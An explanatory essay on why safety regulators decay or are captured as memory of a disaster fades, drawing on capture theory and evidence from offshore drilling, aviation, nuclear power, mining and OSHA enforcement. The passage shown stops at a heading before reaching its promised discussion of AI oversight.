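# Why safety regulators weaken after disasters are forgotten, and whether AI oversight proposals plan for it

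## What does it mean for a safety regulator to decay or be captured?

Governments often create or strengthen safety regulators after a disaster, and some of these agencies weaken again as memory of the disaster fades. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers and spilling several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the US government separated the officials who police offshore drilling from those who lease the seabed to oil companies. A July 2026 order from the Department of the Interior, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, put the two groups back in one bureau.

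People disagree about whether that merger weakens oversight. The department expects it to remove duplicate management, but Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported that Democrats and environmentalists see it as a reversal of the reforms that followed the spill. Critics of such changes tend to describe them as decay or capture. Decay is a gradual loss of a regulator's resources, expertise, independence or willingness to enforce, whatever the cause. Capture is a narrower and more serious charge, that the industry has repeatedly used its influence to steer regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. The difference matters because more money may restore an underfunded agency but will do little for a captured one.

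### What a safety regulator does, and where weakness shows

A safety regulator writes rules, approves designs or operations in advance, inspects them once they are running, and penalises companies that break the rules. It can become weaker at any of these tasks, and the weakness takes a different form in each.

In rule-writing, the usual sign of decay or capture is delay. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) examines five regulatory failures, including that of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw US offshore drilling until 2010. The MMS tried more than once to require a "safety case", a document in which an operator demonstrates that its installation is safe, but the industry, Congress and the White House budget office kept blocking the requirement. Outsiders can track this in the public record by looking for proposals that never become rules and for exemptions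 that multiply.

At the approval stage, officials study a well plan, an aircraft design or a reactor before anyone may use it. The things to watch are how long reviews take, how often the agency refuses, and how much of the checking the applicant's own engineers do. Officials' pay can matter too. Black notes that the MMS tied individual rewards to how quickly officials issued licences. An auditor could have found that incentive in the agency's pay scheme before a well failed.

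The crudest measure of inspection is the number of inspectors. When an explosion killed 29 men at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine in 2010, the country had two mining inspectors, because the government had cut the inspectorate's funding and merged it into the Department of Labour. Counts of inspections are harder to interpret. The US Department of the Interior reports about 11,980 inspections of offshore oil and gas structures in 2025, when it oversaw nearly 1,300 structures of all kinds. That is roughly nine inspections per structure, but the figure doesn't show what the inspectors examined or whether they knew enough to recognise a fault.

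A regulator's penalties should leave records. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2012) told a House committee about the largest fine the MMS claimed to have received between 2000 and 2009. The company that had supposedly paid it could find no evidence that the agency had ever levied it.

All these signs are ambiguous. Fines may fall because companies behave better, and approvals may speed up because applicants have learned what the agency wants to see. Even a sign that clearly means weakness, like New Zealand's two inspectors, doesn't show who or what caused it.

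### Three agencies and their origins

The US regulators of offshore drilling, aviation and nuclear power each have a long record, and only one began as a response to accidents.

The US Geological Survey used to collect the government's royalties on oil and gas from public land, but a commission set up in 1981 accused it of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, Interior Secretary James Watt responded in 1982 by creating the MMS to collect the royalties, and he also made it responsible for offshore leasing and safety.

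Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, after a series of disasters. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard, and the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* records two more mid-air collisions, between civil and military aircraft, in the spring of 1958. Congress passed the law that summer, when jet airliners were about to enter service.

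The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. By 1974, the industry's supporters and critics agreed that separate agencies should do these jobs, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. In March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the commission then put much greater emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and the small equipment failures that can grow into severe accidents.

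Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission for mixing promotion with safety. Eight years later, in 1982, the Interior Department gave the MMS a rather similar mix of duties, with broad support. Combining the duties looked like reform at the time, as did separating them in 2010, which is a reason to be wary of inferring decay or capture from an organisation chart.

### Capture and the proof it needs

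*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives a definition meant to make claims of capture testable. By this definition, regulation is captured when a law or its enforcement is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to the benefit of the companies it covers, and those companies intended this and acted to bring it about.

A single bad decision does not meet that definition. Neither does an industry prospering under a rule, since that can happen by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a good rule happens to suit the industry. For example, the FAA's *Brief History* says that industry leaders urged the first federal aviation safety law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because they believed the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. But passengers also stood to gain from the law, so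 the industry's request alone is not evidence of capture.

Scholars have often inferred capture without ruling out other explanations. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms that had met the federal limit on workplace cotton dust no longer argued for changing it, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss respond that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or public support could equally have kept the rule in place.

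They ask anyone alleging capture to supply three things:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In June 2010 a *Wall Street Journal* columnist wrote that the MMS had operated as a rubber stamp for BP, the company that had leased the Deepwater Horizon. To establish capture, a critic would have to say what adequate oversight of deep-water wells required, show that the agency moved away from it, and show that oil companies' actions caused the change. Friendships between officials and oil company staff make capture plausible but are not enough to prove it.

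Hardly any case passes this test. Carpenter and Moss's nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now abolished agency that controlled entry into the airline business, and even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. Proof is also missing from one of the most quoted documents in the field. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney reasoned that "the older such a Commission gets to be", the more it would incline to the railroads' view. His letter is a prediction by someone with an interest in the outcome, so it doesn't show how the commission went on to behave, though later scholars treated it as evidence that the commission was captured.

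Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. That trade-off seems fair for scholarship. It is harder to accept for a legislator deciding whether to repair an agency before the next accident, because influence is hardest to document when officials have simply come to see problems as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss hold it to the same standard as any other kind, so they count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms deliberately worked for it for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result.

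Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose that overseeing an industry is worth $100 million a year to the public after all costs. If the industry's influence cuts that to $60 million, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. If influence turns the gain into a loss, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency. The degree of capture depends on the harm to the public, not on officials' loyalties. An agency wholly devoted to serving the industry would still count as weakly captured if its rules did some net good. Carpenter and Moss suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere.

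The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory, which shaped the field, describes an industry that acquires regulation and uses it to keep competitors out. With safety, the usual fear is that firms will weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get rules or enforcement made less strict than the statute intended or the public interest would recommend. Deregulation is a natural remedy for the capture Stigler described, but in cases of corrosive capture it would give the firms what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss suggest that where corrosive capture is strong, the answer may be to replace the whole framework with a binding one.

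Recapture is the return of industry influence over a regulator that a reform had made more independent. Proving recapture therefore also requires showing that the reform worked. Carrigan doubts that the 2010 breakup of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) worked, because his evidence suggests it did little to change how the staff responsible for leasing, safety and revenue dealt with one another.

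### Decay, deregulation and delegation

A hypothetical agency may help distinguish capture from the things people confuse it with. Suppose it regulates ferries, and its rules require a yearly inspection of every hull.

In the captured version, the ferry owners' association threatens the agency with lawsuits and lets senior officials know that it offers well-paid jobs. The agency moves to one examination every three years, although its own engineers have found that dangerous cracks can open within two. The charge of capture is justified if letters or testimony show that the association sought this result and that its pressure worked.

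In the decay version, no owner asks for anything. The legislature holds the budget flat for ten years, the experienced inspectors retire, and the annual examination shrinks to a look at the owner's paperwork, though the rule itself has not changed. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bad Times for Good Government* describes this pattern using Steinzor and Shapiro's term "hollowing out", which means that an agency's responsibilities stay the same while the resources to meet them erode. New Zealand's mine inspectorate fits the description. If the ferry owners had lobbied for the flat budget to thin out the inspectors, the same decline would be decay and might also be capture.

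Deregulation is open when, for example, a party campaigns on ending annual hull examinations for ferries, wins, and has the legislature abolish them in a recorded vote. Ferries may become more dangerous as a result, but Carpenter and Moss think this is less likely to be capture than deregulation that starts inside an agency, because voters have had a chance to approve or punish it. They don't rule out capture, since industries can capture legislatures too.

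Delegation means that a regulator assigns its own checking or approval work to the regulated company or another private body. In the ferry case, the law might let the agency accept hull surveys from a private engineering firm that it licenses and spot-checks. This can be sensible if the agency keeps people who could catch a bad survey. The offshore rules that followed Deepwater Horizon came close to delegation. According to Carrigan, they required companies to have outside experts audit their well designs and, later, their safety management systems. A centre that the oil industry had set up inside its own trade association then began work on certifying some of the auditors. An arrangement like that could decay without any change in the rules if the regulator stopped checking the auditors.

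### The failures that get studied

Most of what scholars know about regulatory decay and capture comes from agencies that failed. Black chose five disasters partly because an independent inquiry had followed each one and left a wealth of factual information. Disasters that are prevented get no such inquiry. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarises an argument by Carrigan and Cary Coglianese that critics and lawmakers tend to look to regulation first after a national disaster. A failed regulator is therefore likely to get close attention whether or not it was the main cause, while an agency that has kept its inspectors competent for forty years gives researchers little to write about and is easily overlooked. Carpenter and Moss concede that research has taught us much more about how capture ruins regulation than about what allows regulation to succeed.

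However, a regulator with a good recent safety record may still be weak. Carrigan reports that operations on the US outer continental shelf spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil in the 35 years from 1975 through 2009, against more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. At the end of 2009, someone could reasonably have called the MMS a successful safety regulator. Within months, a single well in the Gulf had spilled more than forty times as much oil as those operations had in the previous 35 years.

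## Why would oversight weaken as a disaster is forgotten?

Scholars have several explanations for why regulators weaken. Some describe an agency that starts out independent and gradually comes to favor the industry, while others think the industry controlled it from the start. The public's forgetting of a disaster matters a great deal in some of these explanations and hardly at all in others.

### Bernstein's ageing agencies

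The best-known account of an agency's life cycle is in the political scientist Marver Bernstein's 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, which studied US federal commissions such as the railroad regulator. Bernstein described four stages. During gestation, people harmed by a business practice campaign for years until legislators pass a law, often a vague compromise. In its youth, the agency has a crusading spirit, but its staff are inexperienced, and the companies they regulate are well organised and ready to fight in court. Meanwhile, the campaigners believe they have won and move on to other causes. By maturity, the agency has lost its political backing and tries to avoid conflict. Its staff rely on precedent and routine, and they start to treat the industry's health as their own concern. In old age, the agency mostly protects the companies it regulates, and legislators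 see little reason to fund it properly. It may take a scandal or an emergency to restart the cycle.

Oversight starts to weaken when the agency's supporters leave, which they do because they succeeded. Crowe (1969) described this pattern in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*. A public outcry forces the creation of an agency, and seeing it at work reassures the people who were angry, so they fall quiet. If Crowe is right, reform itself helps cause the public to forget the disaster.

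Bernstein later had doubts about the evidence. He wrote in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that the idea of industries capturing their regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition", and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of how an industry affects an agency.

### Stigler's acquired regulation

Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it more than anyone else does. His theory does not include an early period when regulators are crusaders.

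Stigler's argument begins with the government's power to compel people, which an industry can use to obtain subsidies, keep out rivals, hamper substitutes for its products or fix prices. A few companies gain, while the losses are spread over everyone else. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which he thought cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 each. That was too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile for anyone, but the oil companies had billions at stake and were few enough to organise. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, notes that Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups are better at getting their members to act together.

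Voters are also at a disadvantage because they choose representatives, not individual policies. A voter who dislikes the oil quota has to weigh it against everything else a candidate stands for, while the oil companies can focus on the quota and offer a party votes, money and jobs. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to try to elect a more compliant successor.

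Stigler's own evidence for this was thin. He found that in the early 1930s US states allowed heavier trucks where railroad hauls were longer and trucks therefore threatened the railroads less. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay the objection that such states may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They add that Stigler's theory fits poorly with what came next. The US government removed many controls on airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it had also adopted extensive environmental rules that industry opposed.

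Stigler assumes that voters were never paying attention, so forgetting plays no part in his argument. The economist Sam Peltzman extended the argument in 1976 in a way that lets forgetting matter. In Carrigan and Coglianese's summary, Peltzman's regulator seeks the best mix of support from every interested group rather than simply obeying the industry. Oversight should then tighten when a disaster makes the public demand more safety, and loosen as that demand fades, even if nobody at the agency has changed their mind.

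### Attention, and what officials do without it

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) tries to explain why the demand fades. Anthony Downs, an economist, described an "issue-attention cycle" in public concern for the environment, which he meant to cover most domestic problems. At first a problem is serious, but only experts and a few interest groups worry about it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are also confident that the government can solve it quickly. Gradually people learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Some become discouraged, some avoid thinking about it and others get bored, and by then a newer problem is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

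Downs thought this happens to problems that hurt only a minority, that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that have stopped being exciting. Industrial safety fits all three conditions fairly well. An offshore blowout kills a small number of workers, many people want cheap fuel, and wells that operate safely don't make the news.

However, Downs thought that the institutions created during the alarm "almost always persist" after attention fades, and that a problem that had been through the cycle would on average get more attention and effort than one that had not. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty, which was still running in 1972 on far less money than its task required. Within a decade Congress had abolished both the office and its successor. An agency that survives on too little money has decayed in the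 sense used here, so oversight can weaken considerably even when institutions persist as Downs expected.

Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence argued in *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest, and the Public Agenda* (1990) that officials have "slack", meaning freedom to adopt policies that well-informed voters would reject, because voters cannot easily watch what they do. Slack shrinks while an issue is on the public agenda, because journalists and political rivals have reason to tell voters what officials are doing, and grows when the issue drops off the agenda.

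How officials use slack depends on what they want. One may trade leniency for the industry's support, while another may follow their own idea of good policy, which could be stricter than the public would choose. Slack therefore makes capture possible but not certain. It also means that an agency could behave well on a decision that makes the news and badly on an obscure one in the same week, so a researcher who studied only the famous decisions would judge it too favourably.

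### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, combined several of these ideas in what he calls the regulatory sine curve. His main case was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) argues that investors are so scattered and poorly organised that smaller, richer groups usually beat them in contests over regulation. A crisis interrupts this, because ambitious politicians can then gain from organising investors who would not have organised themselves, and a reform passes. When the crisis subsides, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back.

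*The Retreat from Systemic Risk Regulation* (Coffee, 2018) gives an extreme example. Dodd-Frank was meant to limit incentive pay in finance, but regulators never adopted any of the elaborate rules they drafted to do this.

The curve is irregular, even in the same essay's examples. The US securities and banking laws that followed the 1929 crash survived largely untouched for about half a century, whereas the retreat from Dodd-Frank began within two years. Coffee suggests that this is because the 1929 crash had more vivid villains and because people find it hard to see their own stake in rules about bank leverage. In Europe reform came more slowly and he saw no comparable retreat, perhaps because no single election can change the direction of the European Union. These explanations are plausible, but Coffee supplies them after the event, and nobody could use the sine curve alone to predict how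 long a reform will last.

Some of the retreat may also be a correction. Coffee accepts that legislators in a hurry can overregulate. He thinks an auditing requirement that grew out of a 2002 law cost smaller companies too much, and that Dodd-Frank probably set the threshold for its closest supervision too low, at $50 billion, though he suspects the later figure of $250 billion is too high. The legal scholar Roberta Romano sees hasty lawmaking as a reason for sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. So a fall in regulation can't be treated as evidence of decay without first establishing how much regulation was right.

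### Captured from the start, or later?

Bernstein argues that a regulatory agency starts out independent and loses that independence as it ages. Stigler thought it was a mistake to look for the point at which regulation went wrong, because it usually served the industry from the start. He wrote that economists who complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission favoured the railroads might as well criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. Coffee agrees with Bernstein that the public can win at first, but he thinks the later erosion follows the end of the crisis and has little to do with the agency's age. Levine and Forrence argue that whether an agency serves the public can vary from one decision to the next.

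These accounts imply different patterns in an agency's record. If Bernstein is right, an agency's early decisions should be its strictest. Under Stigler's account, the industry should have wanted the law and benefited from it from the first year. Coffee's account and Levine and Forrence's both imply that strictness rises and falls with public attention, so even an old agency should become stricter after a new disaster.

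Some historical evidence supports each side. Aviation leaders urged passage of the first federal air safety law in 1926, but the 1958 law that created the FAA followed a series of collisions. Coffee's earliest example of the sine curve, Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, fits Stigler's account much better than his own. Coffee treats the Act, which restricted the formation of companies, as Parliament's reaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares. But Parliament passed it in June, before the shares collapsed, and Coffee himself notes that the company supported it to eliminate competition.

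The disagreement affects how to fix a weakened agency. Replacing it might help if it had simply aged, but on Stigler's account a new agency would face the same politics as the old one. He thought the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the industry.

### How a future job can sustain leniency

It is hard for a company to reward an official for leniency, because no court would enforce the bargain. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows how a company could do this through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry. The paper uses a repeated game, a mathematical model in which players meet repeatedly, so how they behave now affects how others treat them later.

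The model has a policymaker who wants the best outcome for society, a firm that wants profit, and a series of experts who each work for the regulator for one period and then leave. Every period runs as follows:

1. The firm wants to make a new product, which would earn it a benefit *G*. With probability *q* the product is unsafe and would do damage *D* to other people. The damage exceeds the benefit, but the risk is low enough that a policymaker who knew nothing more would allow the product.
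2. The expert examines the product and finds proof of danger if it is unsafe. Nobody else sees this proof. With probability *η* (eta) the expert has no way to hide it, and otherwise can hide it at a personal cost *c*. The expert cannot invent proof.
3. The expert reports publicly, and the policymaker allows the product unless the report contains proof of danger.
4. The firm may offer the expert a job. Later experts can see whether it did, and roughly how well the job pays.

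If this happened only once, the expert would report honestly, knowing that the firm would already have its approval when it made an offer and so would pay no more than the going rate.

Repetition changes the firm's calculation because future experts are watching. Suppose they hide evidence for as long as the firm has always rewarded favourable reports with generous jobs, and report honestly for ever after if it once fails to. The firm can then save a salary today only by giving up all the approvals that hidden evidence would have brought it. The largest premium over the going rate that it can credibly promise is

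*δq*(1 − *η*)*G* / (1 − *δqη*),

where *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm values the next period compared with this one. Collusion can last if the premium is at least *c*.

De Chiara and Schwarz draw their graphs with *q* at 0.5, *η* at 0.8, *G* at 20 and *c* at 0.5. At these values, a patient firm with a *δ* of 0.9 can promise a premium of about 2.8, far more than the 0.5 it costs an expert to hide the evidence. An impatient firm with a *δ* of 0.2 can promise only about 0.43, which is less than that cost, so the experts stay honest. A low *δ* can also represent a firm that rarely deals with the regulator, so collusion is easiest to sustain where the two meet often.

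Their main result is that a secret bribe cannot take the place of the job. The next expert has no way of knowing whether the firm paid the last one, so the firm loses nothing by cheating, and experts foresee this. Paying in advance fails too, because an expert who already has the money gains nothing by hiding the evidence. A job works because it is public, and the firm can always say that it was hiring for skill. (For the same reason, De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a ban on industry jobs only for experts whose reports favoured the firm to a ban on all of them.)

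The two sides never have to discuss any of this, since an expert can see what happened to earlier experts. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires deliberate action by the industry, which is hard to prove when there may be no letter or meeting to find.

De Chiara and Schwarz also review evidence from real agencies, which is mixed. One study found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them, and that the difference shrank when hiring was less likely, as in a recession. The model would predict this. But another study found that government lawyers who pursued accounting fraud more aggressively were, if anything, slightly more likely to join law firms afterwards, although those who went on to jobs in Washington tended to be laxer. Some employers evidently want people who have proved good at enforcement.

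The model explains how leniency could last, but not why it would grow as a disaster recedes, because nothing in the basic version changes with time. In an extension that comes closer to explaining this, an accident can later expose a false report, and the firm or the expert then suffers for it. This makes collusion harder to sustain, so collusion should be easier in an industry where accidents are very rare.

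### What rare accidents do to incentives

Rare accidents can weaken oversight even where nobody is colluding. Suppose that a certain kind of disaster happens on average once in 30 years, with the same chance every year, and that the official in charge serves for four. The chance of at least one disaster in that term is

1 − (29/30)^4 ≈ 0.127,

or about 13%. Roughly seven in eight such officials will leave without having faced one.

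If strict inspection halved the yearly risk to one in 60, the chance of a disaster during the official's four-year term would fall to about 6.5%, a reduction of about six percentage points. But strict inspection also causes friction every year. Companies complain about delays, legislators pass the complaints on, and the inspectors' salaries use up money that the official wanted for other things. If the official considers a disaster 30 times as bad as one year of this friction, strictness throughout the term causes four years of friction and prevents, on average, harm equivalent to slightly less than two.

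The public may be much better off with the inspections. If they cost $10 million a year and a disaster does $6 billion of damage, halving the risk saves an average of $100 million a year, or ten times their cost.

The official's choice is distorted mainly because the official feels much of the friction and very little of the damage. The four-year term is not the main cause, since an official who served for 30 years would face more friction as well as more risk, and the balance would be about the same. Short terms do matter when neglect takes time to cause harm. If an inspector misses a crack that will cause a failure in five years, the official who cut the inspections will have left office by then, and a successor will get the blame.

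Because disasters are rare, officials also learn little from them about whether their methods work. In this example, the chance of going ten years without a disaster is about 71% with lax inspection and about 85% with strict inspection. If someone initially thought an agency was equally likely to be lax or strict, ten years without a disaster should raise their estimate that it is strict to only 54%. Yet a legislator proposing to cut inspections would cite those ten years. Smaller incidents happen more often and could provide faster feedback if they share causes with the disasters.

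### Expertise, outlook and money

Agencies can also weaken because they depend on the industry for knowledge, because their staff come to share its outlook, or because they run short of money. These causes should leave different evidence, even though they may look alike from outside.

An agency that oversees a complicated technology often needs the companies' engineers to explain it. Legislators may pay for specialists after a disaster, but as the specialists leave and the designs change, the remaining officials have to take more of the companies' calculations on trust. To test for this dependence, an investigator could ask officials to reproduce the figures they approved, and have outside engineers check a sample. If dependence is the problem, officials will have missed errors of all kinds, including some that hurt the companies. If nearly all the missed errors favour the companies, ignorance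 alone probably doesn't explain them, though the companies may have been selective about what they disclosed. Hiring better experts could reduce the dependence, but De Chiara and Schwarz find that a policymaker may sometimes do better with less able ones, because a firm has less to gain from winning over someone who would probably have missed the danger anyway.

Officials can come to share the industry's outlook even when they understand the technology well. In his 1961 article, Bernstein argued that safety regulators and companies tend to hold similar views of the public interest, since "No firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor". That is surely true, but a company and the public can still disagree about how much to spend on reducing a small risk, and officials who work with company engineers for years may come to accept the engineers' answer. Researchers could test this by giving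 officials and independent engineers the same disguised cases and comparing their judgements. They could also study officials who are about to retire and have no industry job in view. A shared outlook is the more likely cause if these officials are as lenient as their colleagues, while the prospect of industry jobs is more likely if leniency rises and falls with the industry's hiring, as it did among the patent examiners.

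An agency short of money may have expert, sceptical staff but too few of them. As posts disappear, it should carry out fewer inspections, but each should be as thorough and find as many faults as before. If the money came back, the agency should inspect more sites again and find more faults in total. Inspectors who had adopted the industry's outlook would also visit more sites, but they would still overlook the same things. Investigators would also have to find out whether the industry had lobbied for the cuts.

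## Can the rise and fall of oversight be measured?

Several of these theories predict that oversight tightens when the public is alarmed and loosens when it loses interest. To test this, researchers need records of public attention and of what the regulator did in the same years, and a way to tell whether one affected the other. They have measured attention fairly well but have less evidence about enforcement. The best evidence that publicity affects enforcement comes from routine workplace violations, not from the aftermath of disasters.

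### Attention before and after the Gulf spill

Carrigan measured attention to offshore drilling in three ways. First, he counted the congressional hearings from 1982 to 2012, excluding budget hearings, at which someone from the MMS or a successor agency testified. He sorted them by topic using their titles and summaries, and checked the testimony where these were unclear. One hearing could count under several topics.

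| Period | All hearings | Regulation | Environment | Leasing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 41 | 25 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The total number of hearings nearly halved between the first two periods, and the share on regulation fell from 29% to 2%. The second period had only one hearing on regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Carrigan concludes that by 2012 the pattern looked much as it had before the spill. His figures suggest to me a less complete return, since Congress held three hearings on regulation in 2012 alone, compared with one in the fourteen years before the spill.

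Carrigan measured news coverage by counting articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* that contained the word "offshore" and either "oil" or "gas". There were 20 in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. Coverage was already falling in June, while oil was still pouring into the Gulf, and by August it was only slightly above its usual level. The search is crude because it also counts articles that have little to do with safety. One of two earlier peaks came from a Chinese company's attempt to buy the American oil company Unocal.

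He also used two Gallup polls. When Gallup asked people to choose between economic growth and environmental protection, growth led by 15 percentage points in March 2010. Opinion moved toward the environment during the spill, but by March 2011 growth led by 18 points. The swing was clearer on a question about energy production, where production led by seven points before the spill, the environment led by 16 a month after it began, and production led by nine the following March. Neither question mentions inspections or drilling rules, and the answers probably also depend on the state of the economy.

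All three measures show that attention faded, over a few months in the newspapers and a couple of years in Congress, but they don't show that enforcement did. The Interior Department was still adding rules after the public had lost interest. It made its emergency drilling safety rule permanent in August 2012 and extended its requirements for companies' safety management in April 2013.

### What happened at coal mines

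*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examnes what companies and inspectors did after a disaster. It uses quarterly records for 2000 to 2014 from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects US mines. Five accidents in that period killed at least five people each, and the worst, at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, killed 29. The study leaves out those five mines and looks at the other underground coal mines in the same states. It compares each mine with its own record at other times and with mines in other states in the same quarter. Comparing states makes sense if attention to a disaster is local, and it seems to be, since Google searches for "mining accident" in Utah peaked after the Utah disaster and barely changed after the others.

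In the second year after a disaster, accidents that caused no death or permanent disability were 18% lower at these neighbouring mines, relative to the average, and coal output per hour of work was 11% lower. The estimated fall in deaths was 80%, but the researchers advise caution about that number because deaths had also been unusually low in some quarters before the disaster. They found no clear change in MSHA's inspections, inspection hours, fines or recorded violations at the same mines, so the companies apparently became more careful without extra inspections. The researchers point out that MSHA would have struggled to inspect a whole state's mines more often without more money from Congress.

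The companies' caution may have faded. Over a longer period, Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that minor accidents were about 19% below average in the first year, 14% in the second and 11% after that. The last estimate is too imprecise to show whether the improvement lasted.

The study found no local surge of enforcement that could later fade, but it could easily have missed one. The estimate for inspections in the second year is close to zero, with a margin of error of about a quarter of the average number in either direction. The study also cannot detect anything MSHA did nationwide, because it compares states with one another. Congress passed a stricter mine safety law in 2006, a year in which two of the five disasters happened, and any effect the law had on every state at once would not appear in these results.

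It is also unclear how much of the extra caution was worth keeping. Valuing a life at $6.5 million, the researchers put the safety gains at $1.93 per hour worked and the lost productivity at $4.84. By my calculation, the two would balance only if a life were worth about $18 million. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) reports a smaller gap for mines that inspectors had cited for "flagrant" violations under the 2006 law. Injuries there fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. By either estimate, some relaxation after a disaster could be a correction of excessive caution rather than a decay in oversight.

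Enforcement rose and then fell at mines where someone had died, usually in an accident that killed one person rather than a disaster. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that inspectors spent 61% more hours than average at such a mine in the first year after the death and 24% more in the second. Recorded violations rose by a third in the first year and fines more than doubled, but neither was clearly above normal by the second year. These figures measure fading enforcement directly, though only at individual mines. The decline may be what a good regulator would choose, because minor accidents at these mines had fallen by 14% by the second year and other mines may have needed the inspectors more.

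Drug companies also seem to become less careful with time. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* tests whether a serious error pushes a company toward safety and away from goals such as efficiency, and whether this effect then weakens. The study followed 146 companies from 1997 to 2004, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. After a serious drug error, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results, but its emphasis on safety gradually declined. Francisco Polidoro, one of the researchers, blames the decline partly on media attention fading and partly on the company's own success, since avoiding another error makes it feel safe. The study covers only companies, and regulators' memories could last longer or fade sooner.

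### Does publicity change enforcement?

To show that attention affects enforcement, a researcher needs publicity that varies for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a workplace is. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US workplace safety regulator, unintentionally created such variation with a policy of issuing a press release whenever a company's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release.

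*The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used this kind of cutoff to study other nearby facilities in the same industry. After a press release, whistleblowers at those facilities sent OSHA about 15% more tips, and the increase was larger when the news media covered the release. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

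Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing a causal link between publicity and safety enforcement. It also suggests how forgetting could weaken oversight even if officials don't change, because workers who no longer hear about violations may stop reporting them. But Heese and Leonelli measured what happens when publicity starts, and the effect may not reverse at the same rate when publicity stops. A press release about a fine is also a much smaller event than an explosion that leads the news for weeks.

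Companies respond to the press releases too. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* reported that Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, found 30% fewer violations at facilities in the same industry within 31 miles of the one named in a press release, based on about 311 inspections over three years. Duke University described the improvement from one press release as equal to that from 210 inspections. Together, these studies make counts of violations hard to interpret, because publicity can both help inspectors catch more violations and persuade companies to commit fewer.

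Public pressure can also affect regulators who aren't responsible for safety. *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain* (Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, 2021) found that American electricity companies building nuclear power plants were allowed lower financial returns after protests against the plants. Scrutiny can also increase without a disaster. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) dates a sharp rise in regulatory and political scrutiny of the US nuclear industry to about 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. A researcher who began measuring in 1979 would miss this rise and could attribute too much of the scrutiny to the accident.

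### Political spending and nuclear inspections

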